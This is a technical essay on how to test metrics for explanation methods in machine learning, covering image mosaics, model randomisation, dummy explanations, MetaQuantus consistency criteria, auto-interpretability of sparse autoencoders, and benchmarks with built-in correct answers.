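Peacocks and iguanas apparently overlapped in only one feature, the circle found on both peacock feathers and iguana jowls. In the mosaic that scored 0.82, the circle on the jowl was hardly visible, and the iguanas received about a fifth as much positive importance as the peacocks. In the mosaic that scored 0.49, the iguanas received slightly more than the peacocks. The same pair of classes can therefore have an expected score near the top or near chance depending on which photographs are in the mosaic, although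 these two mosaics are extremes and most will score between them.

Arias-Duart and colleagues used this method of finding pairs to look for faults in a model, and it suits that purpose. They suggest, for instance, adding training photographs of peacocks with no visible eyespots. Using this method to validate the metric would be circular, because a pair selected for its low Focus score will confirm the prediction of a low score whether or not the metric works. The evidence of overlap has to come from something other than the Focus score.

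### Backgrounds and random photographs

A background that only one class has, such as a sofa behind every tabby, doesn't change the expected score for the easy pair, because the importance still falls on the cat photographs. For the difficult pair, backgrounds can make the expected score wrong. If most of the Bernese photographs showed snow and most of the Swiss dog photographs showed grass, the network could separate the breeds by the ground, and precision would be well above chance even though the dogs look alike.

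Objects from one class can also appear in photographs of another. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a method for finding the smallest set of pixels a model needs, includes a photograph for which a small vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The method found visibly different regions for the two classes. These classes may be a poor choice for the easy pair, even though they look nothing alike, because a photograph labelled "ice cream" may well contain sauce, and a mosaic metric would count importance on that sauce as an error.

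Fresz and colleagues also consider that randomly chosen photographs may happen to show dogs that look unusually alike or different. They propose repeating the experiment with new mosaics or using more of them, but expect such chance differences to balance out with the number they had. This seems right for average scores. Grad-CAM's Focus score on ImageNet mosaics had a standard deviation of about 0.085 with the ResNet-18 network that Arias-Duart and colleagues used. If the mosaics are independent, the mean score of 200 mosaics would then have a standard error of $0.085/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.006.

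However, adding more mosaics doesn't help with a background that all photographs of a class share, because every sample of photographs includes it. It also doesn't make up for having only one easy pair and one difficult pair. Results from 200 mosaics of the same two breeds are weak evidence of how the metric would behave on two species of lizard.

### Grid tests on vision transformers

ResNet50 and VGG11 are convolutional networks from the 2010s. Researchers now run similar grid tests on vision transformers, but mostly to rank explanation methods. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, introduced an explanation method for transformers and tested it on 500 two-by-two grids. Each grid has photographs from four different ImageNet classes, all of which the model classifies correctly and with high confidence. The metric is again the grid pointing game, so chance is 25 per cent. (The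 main text of the paper describes the score as whether the single most important point falls on the object, which is a different metric with different expected scores. The formula in the appendix is for the share of positive importance.)

The scores below are percentages for four standard transformers.

| Explanation method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
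| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

AttnLRP and Chefer-LRP are versions of relevance propagation for transformers. All of these scores are above chance but far below 100 per cent. On two B-cos transformers, the models' own explanations reached 79.7 and 87.7 per cent. Wróbel and colleagues picked photographs that the model recognises, which deals with one weakness of Cars/Cats. But they didn't pick classes that look different, so a grid can contain two breeds of dog. That should be uncommon with four random classes out of 1,000, so it can't account for most of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

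Part of the shortfall may come from how the last layer was trained. Gairola and colleagues kept the rest of each network fixed and trained only the last layer, using either the usual objective, cross-entropy, or binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy only compares the outputs with each other, which leaves their common level free. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and penalises a high output for a class that isn't there. With binary cross-entropy, the score of one explanation method for transformers on ViT-B/16 rose from 34 to 50 per cent, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 72.8 per cent. On a ResNet-50 whose features were trained without labels, LRP's score rose from 52 to 92 per cent.

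These jumps make the expected score harder to derive. The photographs were the same and the accuracies were nearly the same, but a prediction of "near the maximum" would have been right for one ResNet-50 classifier and wrong for the other. Neither result would show a fault in the metric. If cross-entropy leaves a large shared component in every output, an explanation that spreads over the whole grid may correctly reflect that component.

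*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 explanation methods on 8 convolutional and transformer models, using single photographs instead of grids. It judges location by whether importance falls inside a box around the object. This setup has no second class, so it has no counterpart to the difficult pair.

### A stronger way to choose the pairs

None of these studies has run the design proposed below. It keeps the mosaics but replaces the human judgement of similarity with measurements of the model.

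The first step is to show the model single photographs from outside the training set and record, for each candidate pair, the fraction for which the output for the correct class is higher than the output for the other class. A fraction near 1 means the model separates the pair, and 0.5 means it can't. This test uses neither an explanation method nor the metric, so it avoids the circularity of choosing pairs by their Focus score.

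The same photographs also give an estimate of $r$. If the "Bernese" output is on average 10 units above its value for a blank image when the photograph shows a Bernese, and 8 units above it when the photograph shows a Swiss mountain dog, $r$ is 0.8. The expected precision follows from the formula:

| Overlap $r$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected precision | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

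The advantage of using the raw outputs is that a shift in their common level affects $r$ and the explanation alike. The numbers apply only to explanation methods whose importance values add up to the output's rise above its value for the blank image, as those of Integrated Gradients are meant to, and only if little of the importance is negative. For Grad-CAM and other methods without this property, $r$ can predict the order of the pairs but not their scores. The formula also assumes that a photograph contributes as much in a mosaic as it does alone, which is doubtful for transformers.

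Second, the test could use a graded series of pairs. For the class "tabby", the partners might run from "sports car" through a breed of dog and "lynx" to "tiger cat", ordered by the model's measurements. A metric that separates only the extremes would pass the test with cats, cars and mountain dogs, but on this series its scores would stay flat except for one jump. Each step needs several pairs so that the result doesn't depend on one odd background.

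The third step is to write down the expected range for each pair before computing any explanation, along with the explanation method and whether it explains one output or a difference between outputs. For $r = 0.8$, the entry might be a mean precision between 0.52 and 0.60 over 200 mosaics. The standard error is likely to be below 0.01 for a method as steady as Grad-CAM, so most of the range's width allows for errors in $r$.

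A tester could already apply part of this to the mountain dogs, using the existing mosaics. A good explanation of "Bernese" minus "Greater Swiss" should have a precision well above 0.5 if ResNet50 separates the breeds on single photographs, and should stay near 0.5 if it doesn't. For their grids, Wróbel and colleagues used only photographs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. That filter suits the easy end of the series, but the tester should not apply it to the dogs, because at the difficult end it would remove the photographs that the model confuses.

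## Random models, dummy explanations and disturbed inputs

The mountain dogs could not be relied on to produce chance-level scores, because the networks may have been able to tell the two breeds apart. A tester can be more certain of the expected score after destroying the information an explanation needs. The tester can scramble the model's weights (its learned numbers), replace the explanation with a worthless one, or add noise to the input until the model's prediction changes.

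### Randomising the model

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared two VGG16 networks, one trained to tell cats from dogs and one with entirely random weights. They used Grad-CAM to explain the output "cat" on 2,812 mosaics. The mean Focus score was 0.94 for the trained network and 0.49 for the random one, close to the chance level of 0.5.

This rules out one way of reaching 0.94 by accident. Many explanation methods tend to highlight prominent, central or high-contrast areas whatever model they explain, and a metric that gave high scores for this would also score a random network highly. In a mosaic, the dogs are about as prominent as the cats, so a map that only highlights prominent areas scores about 0.5.

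A random network could still favour one animal, for instance if the dog photographs had stronger contrasts. With cats as the only target class, this would move the mean score away from 0.5. If the map is the same for both outputs, using each animal in turn as the target class removes the problem, because the two scores add up to 1.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that explanation maps can still look convincing after one or more layers of the network are randomised. Arias-Duart and colleagues repeated that experiment with the Focus score on three networks (InceptionV3, VGG16 and ResNet-18). They randomised the layers one by one, starting with the top layer, nearest the output, until the whole network was random. Randomising the top layer alone lowered the mean Focus score to about 0.5.

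Randomizing the top layer is enough because that layer connects the network's features to the class names. The layers below still respond differently to cats and dogs, but the output called "cat" now depends on a random mixture of those responses. A single random draw of the weights could connect "cat" mainly to dog features, which would push the score below 0.5 on most mosaics. Using more mosaics would not correct this, so a tester should average over several draws.

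The test also needs an explanation method that scores well on the trained network. SmoothGrad averaged only 0.50 on the trained VGG16, so randomising the network could hardly have lowered SmoothGrad's score, and a tester using SmoothGrad alone would have learned nothing about the metric.

### The effect of position

Two target photographs can be placed in a two-by-two grid in six ways. Arias-Duart and colleagues scored 2,812 mosaics for each arrangement, plus a seventh set with random positions. They used Grad-CAM on the trained VGG16, with cats as the target class. Scores tended to be higher when the two cats were next to each other, particularly in the top row. Having both cats on the right rather than the left gave a smaller advantage.

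Importance that spills over the borders may explain part of this, since in a diagonal arrangement both neighbours of each cat are dogs. But it can't explain why the top row did better than the bottom row, because the borders are the same in both cases.

Placing the images at random keeps such preferences from changing the chance level. Suppose a method always puts 60 per cent of its importance in the top half of the mosaic. It would score 0.6 with both cats on top, 0.4 with both at the bottom and, if it has no preference between left and right, 0.5 in the other four arrangements. The average is 0.5, as it should be for an uninformative map. Arias-Duart and colleagues could have corrected for the preferences they had measured, but other classes, datasets or models might not show the same ones.

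### Replacing the explanation

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and score a dummy explanation. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compares three dummies with nine real explanation methods. The dummies are a map of random values, an edge map made with a Sobel filter, and a Gaussian, which is a smooth bright spot in the centre that is the same for every image. The comparison used 14 metrics and 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The networks were ResNet-50 on both datasets and VGG16 on ImageNet only.

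The metrics belong to four families that measure different properties, so the expected rank of a dummy differs between them.

| Family | Property measured | Expected ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (3 metrics) | The map is concise | Gaussian poor, no prediction for the others | As expected |
| Randomisation (2) | The map changes with the model's weights or the class explained | Edge map and Gaussian poor | As expected, but the random map ranked well |
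| Robustness (3) | The map stays stable when the image changes slightly | Gaussian best, edge map and random map poor | As expected for two metrics; the Local Lipschitz Estimate ranked the edge map among the best |
| Faithfulness (6) | The map matches what the model computes | All three poor | No metric met this on every model and dataset |

A top rank for a dummy explanation is sometimes correct. A robustness metric should rank the Gaussian map first because that map never changes. But the random map's good rank under the randomisation metrics is undeserved. These metrics reward a map for changing after the tester randomises the model, and the random map changes every time it is generated. Any explanation method with a random component gets some of the same undeserved credit. Reusing the same random numbers before and after randomising the model would remove it.

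The faithfulness metrics did worst. Pixel-Flipping, which removes pixels in order of importance much as AOPC does, and Selectivity, which removes patches instead, both gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. Monotonicity Arya, which checks whether the model's confidence grows as pixels are added back in order of increasing importance, ranked the Gaussian best on one dataset and worst on the other.

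The good ranks under Pixel-Flipping may come from scattered damage to the image. Stassin and colleagues note that methods with sparse, fine-grained maps usually outperform the others on such metrics. A random map is an extreme case, and removing pixels all over an image soon makes it look unnatural.

It is too strict to expect all three dummies to rank below every real method. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a bright spot in the centre often covers part of the object, and an edge map marks pixels that many networks use. Two of the nine real methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, also had Focus scores close to chance on several networks in the earlier study, so a metric that ranks a dummy level with SmoothGrad may be right. The random map is the safest dummy of the three because its values are unrelated to the image.

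### How much the replacement colour matters

Stassin and colleagues replaced pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value, and compared how each metric ranked the explanation methods for ResNet-50 under each filling. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Selectivity was the most stable metric, with $\tau$ above 0.85 for every pair of fillings. Some values for Pixel-Flipping and Monotonicity Arya were below 0.2.

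If there are no ties, a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs of methods is in the same order in both rankings. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so at $\tau = 0.2$ a different filling reverses the order of about 26 pairs. The filling also affects the agreement between metrics. The correlation between Monotonicity Arya and Pixel-Flipping was −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with one of the random fillings. A metric could therefore pass a dummy test with black pixels and fail it with white ones, so the result applies only to the filling used.

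### Disturbing the input or the model by a measured amount

Full randomisation is one extreme case. MetaQuantus, a set of tests by Hedström and colleagues, adds the opposite case, a disturbance so small that the score should stay the same. A disturbance is minor if it does not change the model's predicted class and disruptive if it does. The tester can check this without knowing the correct explanation.

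The procedure has four steps.

1. The tester scores explanations from several methods on $N$ undisturbed images.
2. The tester disturbs either the image or the model. For images, this means adding random values, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor disturbance and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. For the model, it means multiplying every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a spread of, for example, 0.001 or 2.
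3. The tester generates and scores the explanations again, and repeats the disturbance $K$ times.
4. The tester compares the scores from before and after with two consistency criteria.

The first criterion, intra-consistency, compares the scores of one explanation method:

$$\mathrm{IAC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(\hat{q}, q'_k)$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the list of undisturbed scores, $q'_k$ is the list after the $k$-th disturbance, and $d$ is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is low if the scores have shifted systematically. A good metric should give high p-values after minor disturbances and low p-values after disruptive ones.

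The second criterion, inter-consistency, involves all $L$ explanation methods:

$$\mathrm{IEC} = \frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L} U_{ij}$$

After a minor disturbance, $U_{ij}$ is 1 if method $j$ keeps its rank on image $i$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three methods score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50 before the disturbance and 0.78, 0.75 and 0.50 after it. The first two swap ranks and only the third keeps its own, so this image contributes one third. After a disruptive disturbance, $U_{ij}$ is 1 if the score gets worse.

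The combined score, called meta-consistency, is the average of all four results, with the disruptive p-value reversed so that higher is always better:

$$\mathrm{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathrm{IAC}_{\text{minor}} + (1-\mathrm{IAC}_{\text{disruptive}}) + \mathrm{IEC}_{\text{minor}} + \mathrm{IEC}_{\text{disruptive}}\right)$$

### What MetaQuantus found

The main experiment tested ten metrics on 206 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18 network, three explanation methods and $K = 5$. Each figure in the table below is the mean of the image test and the model test. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results.

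| Metric | What it scores | Combined score | Ranks kept (minor) | Scores worse (disruptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | Fall in output as pixels go | 0.698 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | Change in the map as layers become random | 0.697 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Sparseness | Concentration on few pixels | 0.636 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Change in the map relative to added noise | 0.615 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
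| Max-Sensitivity | Largest change in the map under slight noise | 0.610 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Random Logit | Change in the map for another class | 0.604 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of importance on the object | 0.580 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Complexity | Spread of importance (entropy) | 0.562 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Pointing-Game | Whether the top pixel is on the object | 0.537 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
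| Faithfulness Correlation | Match between importance and fall in output | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

This version of Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of pixels instead of one pixel at a time. It scored 0.34 for keeping ranks, which is about what random ranking would score, since each of the three methods would keep its rank a third of the time. Disturbances too small to change the prediction therefore reordered the methods about as much as ranking them at random would.

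The Pointing-Game has the opposite weakness, as its scores rarely became worse when the tester disrupted the image or the network. It checks whether the most important pixel falls inside the object's outline or the box around it. Hedström and colleagues suggest that a large enough outline allows a high score whatever the quality of the explanation. In support, metrics of this kind reacted more strongly on a dataset of digits where the box covers only a quarter of the image. The Pointing-Game also returns only a hit or a miss, so a miss can't become worse. A mosaic avoids the problem of large outlines by giving the wrong classes as much space as the right one.

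Hedström and colleagues tested their procedure on two deliberately useless metrics. One always returned the same scores, and the other returned random scores from a different range after each disturbance. Each failed the criteria designed to detect it. But the unchanging metric scores 1 on both minor criteria and 0 on both disruptive ones, so its combined score is 0.5. That is slightly higher than Faithfulness Correlation's 0.480, though the difference is well within the published standard deviation of 0.08. The useful baseline for a combined score is therefore 0.5, not 0.

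Most metrics also cannot reach a score of 1. If a minor disturbance moves scores up and down without a systematic shift, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. Eight of the ten metrics had values between 0.39 and 0.59 on this criterion. A metric with some harmless noise could thus be perfect on the other three criteria and still have a combined score of only about 0.875. The p-value also depends on the number of images.

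The results seem to depend little on the choice of network or explanation methods. Four metrics based on object outlines had similar profiles on ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, and changing the set of explanation methods had little effect on the combined score. Hedström and colleagues tried twelve settings of Faithfulness Correlation, with three replacement colours and four group sizes, and the combined scores differed little. Stassin and colleagues found that the filling had a large effect, which is compatible with this result because two settings can be equally consistent and still rank the explanation methods differently.

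The prediction for disruptive disturbances is less secure than the one for minor disturbances, especially for faithfulness, because whether a score should fall to chance depends on what the metric measures. An explanation that correctly describes a disrupted network is still faithful, so a valid faithfulness metric should not lower its score. The Focus score should fall when the tester randomises the network, because it measures whether importance for "cat" lands on cats, and a random network has not learned to connect the two.

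### Random transformers with understandable parts

That distinction matters for a family of metrics used on language models. Researchers often study a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity using a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each latent stands for one recognisable thing. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so another language model writes a description of each one from passages that activate it. An auto-interpretability score then measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active.

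In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this metric on Pythia language models from 2023 with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on three randomised versions. The first had the model's original weights from before training. The second had new random weights throughout, and the third had new random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word).

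They also built a control that should score at chance. It uses the trained model but gives each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so two occurrences of "papers" get different embeddings.

Heap and colleagues used a scoring task called fuzzing for most of their results. A language model receives a latent's description and passages with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored a random sample of 100 latents from each autoencoder.

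The control scored near chance, as predicted, but on the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest model. This may reconcile the result with a 2023 finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

The descriptions of latents in random models were often correct. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent was active on the word "papers", and its description correctly identified that word. Such descriptions deserved their high scores, but it would be a mistake to conclude from those scores that the autoencoder had found something the model learned.

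Random networks can have such latents because they preserve structure from their input. Each token enters the network as the same numbers every time, and fixed random weights transform those numbers in a fixed way. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an input $x$ mixes a few active features $z$:

$$x = Dz + \text{noise}, \qquad Wx = (WD)z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ changes the mixing from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the features $z$ unchanged, so an autoencoder may still find them. In further experiments, small random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in full transformers.

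Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Entropy is low if a latent responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some latents that responded to many different tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised models, entropy tended to stay low, and the latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions. However, entropy alone is a poor measure of quality, because it was also high in the control.

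*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) ran a related test on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, using concept labels, which record whether a named concept is present in each image. The test compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Only metrics introduced in the same paper clearly separated the trained autoencoders from both, and one of them, TAPAScore, fell to nearly zero for the untrained autoencoder and the random activations. The test didn't include a randomised CLIP, so it doesn't show whether TAPAScore would avoid the problem found in Pythia.

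### What a chance-level test cannot detect

A metric can score worthless explanations correctly and still fail to rank good ones correctly. Suppose a tester changed the Focus score so that every mean above 0.6 became 0.94. The random VGG16 would still score 0.49 and the trained one 0.94, so the altered metric would pass the randomisation test with the same figures as the original. But it would give Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ the same score on the trained network, where Arias-Duart and colleagues measured 0.94 and 0.76. A change that reversed the order of all means above 0.6 would also pass, as long as Grad-CAM's score stayed well above chance. To detect either fault, a tester needs several better-than-chance explanations whose correct order is known.

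## Cases where the correct explanation is built in

A tester can check whether a metric ranks explanations correctly by taking a correct explanation and damaging it in steps. The metric should give the undamaged version the best score and each damaged version a worse score than the one before it. This test requires a model whose correct explanation is beyond dispute.

### Damage on three inputs

Take the function $f = 3a + b + 0c$ with all three inputs at 1, and remove an input by setting it to 0. Removing $a$ lowers the output by 3, removing $b$ lowers it by 1, and removing $c$ changes nothing, so the correct importances are (3, 1, 0). Faithfulness correlation, which compares the importances with these drops, gives the following scores:

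| Importances of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Damage | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | None | 1 |
| (1, 3, 0) | Two values swapped | 0.14 |
| (0, 1, 3) | Order reversed | −0.93 |

The scores fall as the damage grows, so the metric passes. But adding 10 to every value gives (13, 11, 10), which still scores 1, because a constant shift doesn't change a correlation. Anyone reading that explanation would think that $c$, which has no effect, matters almost as much as $a$. A tester should therefore damage the explanation in more than one way.

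### Two inputs that can replace each other

If $f = \max(a, b)$, again with both inputs at 1, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both drops are 0. Correlation with a constant list is 0/0, so the metric's score is undefined. Yet both inputs matter, since removing them together lowers the output to 0.

To say how much each input matters, we need a rule for sharing the credit. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which SHAP approximates. To compute it, we add the inputs one at a time, record how much each addition changes the output, and average each input's changes over all possible orders. Whichever of $a$ and $b$ comes first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

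Adding a small third term makes the failure harder to notice, because the score is no longer undefined. For $f = \max(a, b) + 0.1c$, the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and the drops are (0, 0, 0.1). The correct explanation scores −1, the worst possible score, while an explanation that gives all the importance to $c$ scores 1.

AOPC does better here because it removes inputs cumulatively. Removing $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order lowers the output by a running total of 0, 1 and 1.1, so the AOPC is 2.1/4 = 0.525. Removing $c$ first gives 0.325. This case can therefore distinguish between two metrics that both rely on removing inputs.

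The effect of one input while all the others are present is a legitimate quantity, and it is zero for $a$ and $b$, so faithfulness correlation can be defended as measuring it. But this effect is a poor guide to importance in photographs, where a network may recognise a cat from either ear alone.

### Building the answer into the data

For larger models, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(D-|S|-1)!}{D!}\left(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right)$$

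where $D$ is the number of inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output to expect from the model when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Computing $v(S)$ requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones. With real data, this can only be approximated, often from very few similar cases.

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by generating the data. Its library, XAI-Bench, draws inputs from distributions with known formulas, such as the multivariate normal, and computes labels from the inputs by a fixed rule. The model then learns from these data as usual. Because the formulas are known, we can calculate how the value of one input changes the expected value of another. For two normal inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, knowing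 that $x_2 = 1$ changes the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to $\rho$.

The function $v(S)$ can be defined in two ways, which can give different correct answers. Suppose the model returns $x_1$, the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.5, and both inputs equal 1. One definition uses the known inputs to estimate the missing ones. Learning $x_2$ first then raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it second adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$, even though the model never uses $x_2$. The other definition, which a test of faithfulness needs, treats the missing inputs as independent of the known ones and gives 1 and 0. XAI-Bench offers both definitions. Liu and colleagues call the first "true to the data" and the second "true to the model", terms they take from earlier work.

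XAI-Bench is designed to test explanation methods, but its published results also allow a rough test of metrics. Liu and colleagues used five metrics to score six explanation methods and a set of random importances. One of the metrics, correlation with the reference Shapley values, provides a reference ranking of these seven. The table below, calculated from the published scores, shows how well the rankings from the other four metrics agree with it. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

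| Metric | Artificial data, neural network | Simulated wine data, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Infidelity | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Monotonicity | −0.07 | 0.82 |

ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the inputs ranked most important from the training data, trains a new model and measures how much worse the new model performs. Infidelity compares the change in output under random noise with the change that the importance scores predict. Monotonicity adds inputs in order of importance and checks whether each one changes the output more than the next.

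Only faithfulness correlation agreed well with the reference in both cases. The artificial labels probably helped, since they are sums of functions of single inputs, with no terms like $\max(a, b)$. ROAR went from almost perfect agreement to almost none, so passing on one dataset and model is weak evidence that a metric will pass on another. These figures are rough, since they compare only seven sets of importances and some of the scores are very close together. They also depend on accepting Shapley values as the correct answer. On the artificial data, breakDown came last of the seven when compared with Shapley values but first on monotonicity, and Liu and colleagues point out that its greedy choice of inputs suits that metric.

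The three-input function can also expose mistakes in a formula. Adding the inputs of $3a + b + 0c$ in the correct order changes the output by 3, 1 and 0, so monotonicity should be 1. But the inequality in Liu and colleagues' printed monotonicity formula is the reverse of their description in words. Taken literally, the formula gives the correct order 0 and the reversed order 1. Their formula for faithfulness correlation also uses the absolute size of each drop but keeps the sign of the importances. For $3a - b + 0c$, the correct importances (3, −1, 0) would then score 0.84, and the incorrect (3, 1, 0) would score 1. These may only be printing errors, and running the small cases on the code would show within seconds whether they are.

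### Building the answer into the model

A tester can also construct the model so that certain explanations must be wrong. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele did this with two-by-two grids of photographs. They passed each photograph through the network's convolutional layers separately and gave each one its own classifier head, the final stage that turns features into class outputs. The head for the top-left photograph has no connection to the other three, so an explanation of its output is wrong if it assigns them any importance.

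This removes the difficulty with the two breeds of mountain dog, because features of the wrong dog can no longer raise the output. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the output depends on it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the experiment to deeper networks. In one of its examples, Grad-CAM highlights a butterfly in the bottom-right square, although the butterfly could not affect the output.

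Both studies generated 2,000 explanations per method and tested explanation methods, not metrics. But the same grids would give exact predictions for metrics. Suppose a map puts all its positive importance on the connected photograph, and the tester replaces a share $q$ of that importance with importance spread evenly over the grid. The share that falls on the correct square should be

$$1 - \tfrac{3}{4}q$$

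which falls from 1 to the chance level of 0.25 as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. For AOPC, removing any number of pixels from the disconnected photographs should give exactly 0, whatever colour replaces them. In an ordinary network, Rao and colleagues note, a removed patch can still influence the output through its shape and position.

However, separate heads establish only which photograph mattered, not which of its pixels, so these grids can't be used to test whether a metric detects damage inside the correct square.

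*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) goes further by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so every step of the calculation is known. Each network has one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, a logical "or", or an input that cancels another. The paper also tests only explanation methods, by measuring the squared difference between a method's importance scores and the correct ones.

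On the weighted sum, six of the seven methods had an error of 0.000, and the other, a version of LIME, had 0.005. A large error on a case this easy points to a fault. In another simple network, some inputs add the same amount to every class output. The softmax function cancels these additions, so the importance of those inputs should be zero. Six methods had an error of 0.000, and DeepLIFT had 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to how Captum, a widely used software library, implements DeepLIFT. After they corrected the implementation, the error was 0.000.

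Even in these cases, the correct importances depend partly on a convention. Lee and colleagues usually define an input's importance as the drop in output when the input is set to 0. Faithfulness correlation compares importances with these same drops when it removes inputs by setting them to 0, so it would give importances defined this way a perfect score on any function, including functions where they are misleading. For the logical "or", Lee and colleagues use a different rule. When both inputs are true, removing only one doesn't change the output, so they divide the total change equally between the two.

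When two inputs interact, the order of removal also matters. Suppose $x$ has a weight of 1 when a switch $c$ is off and 3 when it is on, and both $x$ and $c$ equal 1. Lee and colleagues remove $x$ first and give it the whole 3, leaving $c$ with 0. The Shapley values are 2 for $x$ and 1 for $c$. On their interaction network, the method that estimates Shapley values had an error of 0.073, while multiplying each input by its gradient had an error of 0.000. At least part of that gap comes from different definitions of importance. A metric test should therefore either use functions on which the common definitions agree, such as the weighted sum, or state in advance which definition it uses.

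### What the model uses may differ from what the designer planted

Building the answer into the data works only if the model learns the intended rule. Suppose two columns always contain the same number, and the designer computed the label from the first. A model that uses the second column, or the average of both, predicts equally well. The planted explanation (1, 0) is wrong for that model, so a metric that gave it a low score would be correct. Lee and colleagues say they use handmade networks because many different models can fit the same data.

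Their own image experiment shows how hard the problem is to detect. They placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds that carried no information about the label, and trained a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. Three explanation methods put about 95 per cent of the importance on the object for the convolutional network, but only 68 to 71 per cent for the transformer. The planted answer was the same for both models, so it doesn't show whether the transformer responded to the background or the methods explained it badly. The models' accuracies, 86 and 82 per cent, don't help much either.

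A network with handmade weights or separate heads avoids this problem, because its designer knows what can affect the output. But results on simple models may not hold for complex ones. Tomsett and colleagues found such a difference with their rule-generated images, which resembled those in tests of human visual reasoning. They mention it only in a footnote without figures, so readers can't tell how large it was or which metrics it affected.

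Lee and colleagues provide some figures, although for explanation methods. They repeated their tests on ordinary networks trained on the same data.

| Behaviour | Explanation method | Error, handmade network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input cancels another | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Inputs interact | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Logical "or" | Input × gradient | 3.287 | 0.066 |

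A trained network can thus be harder or much easier to explain than the handmade one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several neurons, so gradients vanish less often. The trained networks also made some mistakes, so part of the error in their explanations may arise because the built-in explanation is no longer correct.

Separate heads are a good compromise between these extremes. The network keeps the features it learned from ImageNet and loses only the connections between photographs. This is not how the network normally works, but it is much closer to ordinary use than a handmade function of three inputs.

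### Damaging the explanations of ordinary networks

A tester can avoid constructed models by damaging explanations of an ordinary trained network, but then nobody knows whether the undamaged explanation was correct. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tested metrics this way in *F-Fidelity*. They generated explanation maps with established methods and mixed in noise at six levels, from 0 to 100 per cent. More noise should make an explanation worse, so the six versions have an expected ranking.

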